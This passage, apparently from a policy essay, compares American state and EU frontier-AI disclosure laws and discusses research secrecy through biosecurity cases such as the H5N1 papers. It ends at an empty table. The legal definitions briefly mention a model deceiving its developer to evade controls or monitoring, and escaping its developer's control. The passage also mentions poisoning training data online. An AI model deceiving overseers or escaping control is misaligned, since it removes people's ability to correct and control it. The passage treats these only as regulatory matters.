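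To last, a disclosure system would at least have to be compulsory. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) draw on the history of social media to propose that AI developers publish regular reports with standard contents. Google began reporting government demands for content removal and user data in 2010, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published similar reports. Then new voluntary reporting from the major platforms fell steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page. Under voluntary reporting, each company also chose what to measure and how.

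Winter and Bullock take the other view, that disclosure prepares the government for rules it may need later. An agency that receives reports learns how to analyse them and keep them secure. They would add channels for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute, and the capacity to test models before release. They argue that this has to begin early because institutions take years to build. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost, with a negligible burden on companies. That is hard to reconcile with mandatory government testing, which they also propose and which is a form of approval if a company has to wait for the result.

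The choice affects how legislators should write the law. Investors and researchers who rely on permanent reports need the same categories every year so they can compare companies. An agency that is still learning needs the power to change its questions and a government willing to act on the answers. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the federal government's voluntary review scheme of June 2026 was a reduced version of a draft that the president had withdrawn because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

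### Disclosure as a way to avoid deciding

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, is more critical of California's history. He thinks legislators there wanted to regulate AI, could not work out what to require, and settled for transparency. He sees the same pattern in the dispute over algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that one such program was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future offenders than white ones. The obvious remedy was a numerical standard of fairness, but computer scientists then showed that when rates of reoffending or rearrest differ between groups, no algorithm can satisfy several intuitive definitions of fairness at once. Political attention moved to bills requiring companies to disclose whether they had used biased data. Musser objects that disclosing biased data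 does nothing to end discrimination, and that companies might prefer a clear numerical limit that let them keep their data private.

Similarly, a compulsory report under European law revealed that the social media company X had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Polish, Dutch and Hebrew. The duty to report this gap did not oblige X to hire anyone.

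Ball and Ramakrishnan had offered an answer a year before Musser wrote. They hold that AI regulation should, at least for now, mainly aim to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. If legislators can't agree because they lack facts, it is sensible to collect the facts first. This works better for dangerous capabilities than for Musser's example. Data can't settle which definition of fairness a legislature should adopt, because that is a choice between values, but whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold, is largely a question of fact.

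Musser's alternatives, numerical performance standards or existing liability law, are also weaker here. A numerical standard needs an agreed measure of danger, and Guha and colleagues found none for catastrophic risk. Liability can make a company more careful, but damages come only after the harm. Still, the reply answers only half of his objection. Better information may help legislators agree on a rule, but until they pass one, a company can report a dangerous fault and leave it unrepaired unless another law forbids it.

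## What disclosure rules require

Besides requiring reports, California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. But the developer writes the framework itself, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for it. The developer may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

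New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, all three laws share a basic template, with some additions in Illinois. The European Union's rules cover more companies and give officials access to more information.

### Who has to disclose

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California statute, which uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report at release and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause names only the large ones.

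The count of operations includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that adjust a model after its original training. This only partly addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to training thresholds, because the count leaves out the computing power a finished model uses to answer.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

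New York uses the same definitions. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

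### What the public can read

A large developer's published framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the precautions it takes once a capability passes them, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. The developer must also explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year.

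The California and New York frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. An earlier version of the California bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required specific detail about testing procedures. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A vague description that satisfies California's law might therefore fall short of New York's, though no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

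The second public document is a report that the developer publishes before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Most of this would appear in ordinary product literature. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither California nor New York requires developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer can truthfully report that none took part.

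Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same reporting duty in Illinois, which a developer can also meet by publishing a system card, the technical document many companies already release with a new model. Because the report can appear on the day the model is released, outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is not a violation.

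### What only officials receive

Of the requirements in these laws, the reports on internal use come closest to research. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a developer needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

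Officials get a summary of "any assessment", so what they learn depends on what the developer has assessed. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. But a developer that commits only to occasional, narrow assessments will have little to summarise. Neither law expressly entitles officials to see the full assessment.

Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so nobody can get them through the kind of request journalists have used to get biosafety records. New York's exemption refers to summaries under section 1421 of the act, apparently by mistake, since the duty to send them is in section 1422.

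Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the California and New York laws define in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

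The definition is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the first item would not apply, however serious the security failure. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens, by contrast, have to report every theft. Only the fourth item clearly covers a near miss, and the developer has to judge whether the deception raised the risk enough to count.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments,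 Illinois has the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits, and ordinary reports there go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The public will see anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents in annual reports, which start in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar report in Illinois, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies are above the revenue threshold, officials may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

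Officials outside New York could learn more than the public does. New York may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and the copies stay exempt from disclosure under the state's records law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Without sharing, a state that has no law of its own might know nothing about an incident that another state had on file.

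### Registration and audit

New York also has a register. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of oversight costs. The wording resembles a licence, but the section states no ground for officials to reject a complete statement. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

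The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. It contains nothing about the models, unlike the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. But the New York duty applies to development as well as release, so it starts earlier. The state will publish the list of registered developers without the contact details.

A company that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that must register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may also take enforcement action, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

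New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, runs the portal, and developers pay for the oversight. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

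The office can also make rules, and may consider requiring more reporting if that would help safety and transparency. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the department can't change them itself.

Illinois requires more checking than either state. Large developers there must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law also requires registration, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises further rules on auditors' access and on reporting,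 keeping and publishing the results.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary, which the public could not have requested. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill. New York's final act also omits audits, along with the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

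### Employees who report from inside

Under every duty described so far, the developer decides what its documents contain, but an employee may know that a summary left out the worst test result. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, or from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't mention journalists. Other employees, such as an engineer who sees something alarming, must rely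 on California's general whistleblower law.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, which matters because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that set Illinois apart.

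### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to models that companies place on the EU market. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. California's AB 2013 has a comparable requirement for training data.

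More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission publishes a list of these models.

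A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a detailed report on its risks and safeguards. They publish summaries only where the public needs that information to assess or reduce systemic risk.

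In California, by contrast, the public can read the framework, subject to redactions, while officials receive only summaries about internal use. European officials can see more of the technical record, but the European public is guaranteed less of the safety record. A regulator deciding whether to intervene would learn more from Europe's documents, though an engineer at a rival company would probably learn more from California's.

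The Code also defines incidents more broadly. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, is reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt. Other deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The three American laws do not spell out a power to stop the distribution of a dangerous model after release.

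### The four sets of rules compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; exempts academic research at universities in the state | Closely follows the other two; audits above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
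| What is public | Framework; release report; annual incident summary | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Framework; release report; annual incident summary; some audit results | Summary of training content; list of systemic-risk models; safety summaries where needed |
| What only the regulator sees | Internal-use summaries; individual incident reports | The same | Individual incident reports | Technical documentation on request; full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
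| Deadlines | Report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Report by release; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Report by release; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Notification in two weeks; first incident report in 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Audit | None required | None required | Annual and independent | No annual audit; Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
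| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But a company could be fined for several violations of the American rules, and it would also have to consider its reputation and the chance that legislators would respond with stricter rules.

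### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal would replace the state laws with one national system. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that four other members from both parties joined the release and that the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years.

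According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft has its own rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and provides for independent verification organisations. The draft would leave most state power over the use of AI in place. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a split in which Washington would govern development and the states would largely keep authority over deployment and consumer products. The California, New York and Illinois laws mainly regulate developers' conduct, so they fall in the area Congress would take over.

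The sponsors released the text for comment, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted the next day that nobody had formally introduced it. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). New York was still preparing to enforce its own act in mid-November, so Congress had evidently not displaced it.

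Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. If the federal duties matched the state ones, developers would disclose about as much as before and follow one set of deadlines. But the states could not tighten their rules for three years, which is a long time when the models change every few months.

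Two Senate bills from 2025 would add further duties. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the industry who act as whistleblowers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model, which is closer to licensing than to disclosure.

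The states have also planned for federal rules alongside their own. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois extends this option to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster. A federal law could therefore reduce duplicate paperwork without abolishing any state law.

### Minutes of biosafety committees

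In biology, the public can sometimes see a committee's review of an individual project. An American institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews all such research at the institution, including projects the NIH doesn't fund. It must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. Under the NIH Guidelines, many experiments can't start until the committee approves them.

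For years, anyone could ask for a committee's minutes. The Sunshine Project's 2004 study of the committees relied on such requests. A newer NIH policy requires institutions to post on a public website the approved minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. NIH also publishes the committees' membership lists.

The minutes must record the main points of discussion and the reasons for decisions in enough detail to show that the committee did its job. A neighbour can therefore learn which kinds of work a laboratory proposed and what conditions the committee set, and a reporter can notice if a committee approved 20 projects in half an hour. Institutions may remove private or proprietary information, but NIH expects them to do so sparingly and consistently.

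Some scientists worry that open minutes will expose them to harassment. Minutes can link a named researcher to a pathogen and a building, and research on dangerous viruses has attracted intense hostility since the COVID-19 pandemic. Committee members have a similar concern because their names are public, and community volunteers have no university security office to call. Members who expect hostile readers may also speak less frankly or approve vaguer minutes, which would make the record less useful.

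Most of this information was already available on request, so the policy mainly made it easier to find. Website visitors can also stay anonymous, whereas people who request a document usually leave a name. Institutions could reduce the danger by withholding names and room numbers while still publishing the description of the work and the reasons for approval. The public would then find it harder to see whether the same researcher had repeated problems, but the institution and NIH would still know.

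### Research and released products

The AI laws require nothing like these minutes. In the earlier example, a company trains a powerful model, uses it internally for a year and then releases it. If the company already has enough revenue, California's framework duty applies from the start of training, and New York will also require it to register. During the year of internal use, officials in both states would receive summaries of its risk assessments. The release report, with test results for that model, would come only at the end of the year.

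In Europe the company might have to notify the Commission during training, as soon as it knows the model will pass the threshold. The Act otherwise excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the company never sold the model or used it in a product, most European duties might never apply, however dangerous the model was. The Code asks signatories to start assessing risks during development, but only for models they intend to sell.

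The American revenue test leaves another gap, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and train a model far above the computing threshold without becoming a "large" developer. It would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries. If it also kept the model to itself, it would not have to produce a release report, and its only remaining obligations would be to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. Sharing the model with outside testers wouldn't change this, because the laws don't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so some government work could be exempt.

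A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would close part of this gap. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, it would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue, and make the current maximum penalties apply daily. It would require annual outside audits, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.

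The bill would also require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out themselves. The four existing sets of rules require developers to describe the risks of their models and how they manage those risks, but not their research projects. Even under the bill, developers would not necessarily have to report an experiment if people ran it instead of a model.

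## The case for keeping research secret

Under the disclosure laws, AI developers report on risks and precautions but can keep most of their research secret. Defenders of secrecy support this, arguing that companies need a way to profit from research they have paid for and that some findings could help people who want to do harm.

### What a company loses when it discloses

Research is expensive, and much of it fails. If a company had to publish its results, competitors could use them without paying for the failures, and investors would have less reason to fund the next project. Patents and copyright address this problem by giving an owner exclusive rights in work that everyone can see. But they are poorly suited to AI models, and Musser thinks trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have.

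A model's weights come from a mathematical training process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. A patent application must define a specific invention, and a patent can't cover an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm. Most progress in AI comes from better data selection, more computing power, management techniques and practical know-how, which intellectual property law protects only as trade secrets.

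A trade secret is also easier to lose than a patent or copyright, which remains valid after publication. A trade secret loses its protection once the public knows it, and no court can make it secret again. Wrongful disclosure is therefore worse than wrongful secrecy, because a government can order disclosure later but cannot undo it.

Disclosure can also make a model easier to copy or sabotage. An outsider can train a smaller model to behave like a larger one, for far less money, using only the larger model's answers to questions. Details of the training process would make imitation easier. Even a general account of how a company collects its data could help someone plant misleading material online for its next model to learn from, which would harm users as well as shareholders.

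It is less clear how much research would stop without secrecy. Musser gives no figures on investment, and a company with more computing power, better staff and more customers would keep those advantages after disclosing its methods. The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and detailed methods. Knowing only that a model failed a safety test would save a competitor little money, so the case for keeping that secret is much weaker.

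### Knowledge that helps the wrong people

Protection against biological weapons has traditionally meant guarding materials, such as vials of listed pathogens. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that information is increasingly the greater concern. It uses "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

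Publication can also reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) suggested in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) that scientists might delay publishing some findings until countermeasures were widely available. Similarly, an AI developer could fix a flaw in a model's safeguards before publishing the details.

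Secrecy can also keep useful results from a rival state. Around the start of the Second World War, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard began to withhold their results so that Nazi Germany could not use them. As Mark and Scher recount, one unpublished report showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Publishing the American result might have changed the direction of their programme. But secrecy worked unusually well here because the Germans had tried to establish the same fact and failed. A rival AI laboratory may well discover an unpublished technique for itself.

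*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes beyond secrecy and proposes banning some AI research, because better methods can make models more capable even if nobody uses more computing power to train them. The ban would also cover research into more efficient AI chips. Within each country, restrictions could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

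Researchers may also be poorly placed to decide what is safe to publish. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) point out that judging a security risk can take expertise or classified information that scientists lack. Scientists and publishers also have career and financial reasons to publish. In 2005 the NSABB unanimously supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, but the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

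### More than a choice between open and secret

Lewis and colleagues accept that information can be dangerous, but they reject a simple scale from open to secret. How dangerous a finding is depends partly on who might use it. Something that would help a hostile government may be useless to a terrorist without money, equipment or practical skill. Sharing an easily discovered finding adds little risk if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. Sharing the same finding is riskier if they are many and unskilled, because most of them may be unable to discover it alone.

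Publicly renouncing a weapon or warning about it can also encourage others to develop it. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers considered the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Late attempts to keep a paper secret have a similar drawback, because people learn from the public dispute which paper to look for.

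Secrecy probably prolonged a false alarm about botulinum toxin. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. With the journal's permission, they withheld the genetic sequence because nobody had developed an antidote. They were trying to act responsibly, but few other groups could then work on an antidote or check the claim. When other laboratories received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

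Lewis and colleagues propose that scientists consider the danger before starting work, and estimate how much the results would help people with good and bad intentions. Scientists should then release the information in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. For the botulinum toxin, which seemed more suited to terrorism than to mass killing, this approach favours at least limited disclosure. For the mousepox experiment, the worst case was a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine, so the reasons for publishing had to be stronger. The Australian government had one, and preferred publication largely because another team might otherwise make the same kind of virus without realising the danger.

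Scientists have options between full publication and secrecy. They could check the identity of anyone who asks for the details, or publish a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for such decisions at a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research organisation. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores together place a project in one of four risk categories. Low-risk work can proceed without restriction. A riskier project might continue without publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation would stop it. The procedure relies heavily on self-regulation, which Atanda and colleagues admit can fall short.

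### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a standard model for human flu. H5N1 had infected few people, but more than half of them had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

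The board spent hundreds of hours on the papers, all in closed meetings. In December it advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main concern was deliberate misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, though it also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. The government passed the advice on as "non-binding" recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The editors would consider redaction only if flu researchers and surveillance teams around the world could still get the full results.

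Fouchier wanted to publish everything. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes his argument that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stamp out a dangerous outbreak quickly. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than engineering this virus. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the adversaries in this case. Publishing less would give less help to people who wanted to misuse the research, but it would also make the natural virus harder to monitor and control.

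In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that a WHO meeting the next month led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. Members heard new epidemiological findings and a classified security briefing, and one of the researchers clarified that the altered virus was not lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also learned that the government still had no secure way to share the withheld details. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Ken Berns, a board member, said afterwards that they "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for sharing the details and no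 agency would take on the job. In April the health secretary and the director of the NIH accepted the new advice, as The Scientist reported.

The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous, but it had also found that nobody could carry out the compromise it wanted. In its draft report that November, it described the choice as a "binary" one between open publication and severe restriction, such as classification.

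Meanwhile, the Dutch government claimed the power to block publication, which the board lacked. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish, under European rules that covered applied but not fundamental research. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he resisted at first, but he faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied, and officials granted the licence in April, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence, which left open whether a government can treat a scientific paper as an export.

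Confidentiality damaged trust in the board. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on it, recalls in *H5N1* that people who had not read the papers made unfounded assumptions about them and that some leaks misrepresented the discussions. Members had sworn to keep the proceedings confidential, so they could not correct the record. Kathleen Vogel, a Cornell University researcher who studied the dispute, wrote for the American broadcaster PRI that key intelligence analysts had no access to the manuscripts or the board's deliberations. The intelligence agencies became involved only after the first recommendation, and analysts came to doubt the board's expertise. The board therefore had little help from people who study terrorists when it judged what they might do.

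Ehrlich thinks the NIH and the researchers should have looked for security problems while the experiments were being designed. She would replace the board with an independent presidential commission. The agency that funded a project would have only a limited role in discussing it, because it has a stake in publicising research it thought worth funding.

### What the American government can stop

In a 2016 report quoted by Evans and colleagues, the NSABB acknowledged that the government cannot order redactions to scientific publications it does not own or control. The government has more influence over research it funds. Under a March 2012 policy, agencies could ask researchers to redact papers voluntarily or could classify the work, subject to the protection for fundamental research in NSDD-189. Funding conditions can also apply to laboratories in other countries. According to *Principals,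 Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier's laboratory had to follow NIH policies and relevant American regulations as a condition of its funding.

A company that pays for its own research does not have to meet such conditions. Apart from the special rules on nuclear information and patent applications, the government would usually need a court order to stop it from publishing. American courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. When the information itself is dangerous, punishing the publisher afterwards is no substitute for preventing publication.

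In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified Defense Department research. The Supreme Court found that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect judges to apply a test from this case, that of direct, immediate and irreparable harm, to secrecy rules for AI research. In 1979, a court granted a rare prior restraint against *The Progressive*, but another newspaper soon published a letter on the same subject and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the "born secret" doctrine. The episode also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once another has the material.

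Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but they think a ban on publishing AI research would need hard evidence of danger to pass that test. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in 2025 Mark and Scher could cite no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. They expect courts to protect academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

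They also think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which the courts sided with a researcher who challenged a licensing rule that kept him from publishing his encryption software, though the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Weights probably have less protection because they are instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas. If this is right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than from publishing a paper on how to train one.

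Requiring a licence to release a model could still restrict speech, so Mark and Scher recommend that the agency have clear standards, decide promptly and justify any refusal, and that the company be able to appeal to a court. They find some support for licensing in a Supreme Court case about a group that wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The court let the government forbid the lessons without proof that either organisation planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think judges might accept a similar argument about AI help with biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract.

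Evans and colleagues think some censorship is justified. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as deadly and contagious as smallpox, they would let the government restrict the method to people who needed it to develop defences. But they point out that authoritarian governments routinely call speech dangerous in order to suppress it. They would not let an agency censor research based on its own cost-benefit assessment without outside oversight.

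### Hidden errors and alarmed neighbours

Secrecy hides mistakes as well as dangerous facts. Few people could check the claim about botulinum toxin, and a company's belief that its model is safe may go unchallenged for the same reason. Competitors may also repeat a dangerous mistake that another company kept secret. Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that a few qualified outsiders are enough to check a claim, since a few laboratories did correct the botulinum claim once they had the bacteria. But someone has to arrange the access, and the government could not do so in the four months between the two NSABB recommendations on bird flu.

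Secret defensive research can also alarm other countries. To prepare for a biological attack, a government may need to study the weapons an attacker could use, and foreign governments may not be able to tell this work from a weapons programme. *One Study, Two Paths* warns that classifying research could undermine cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Classified tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack might raise similar suspicions.

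A government could partly reassure others by declaring which laboratories do defensive work and what it is for, while keeping the methods secret. A suspicious government would probably want to see the methods most of all, but publishing everything could also provoke others, as Japan's reaction to the Geneva protocols suggests.

### Danger, embarrassment and profit

One document can contain dangerous, commercially valuable and merely embarrassing information. Suppose an AI developer writes a report on a safety test that its model failed. Different parts of the report call for different treatment:

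| Part of the report | Reason for secrecy | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
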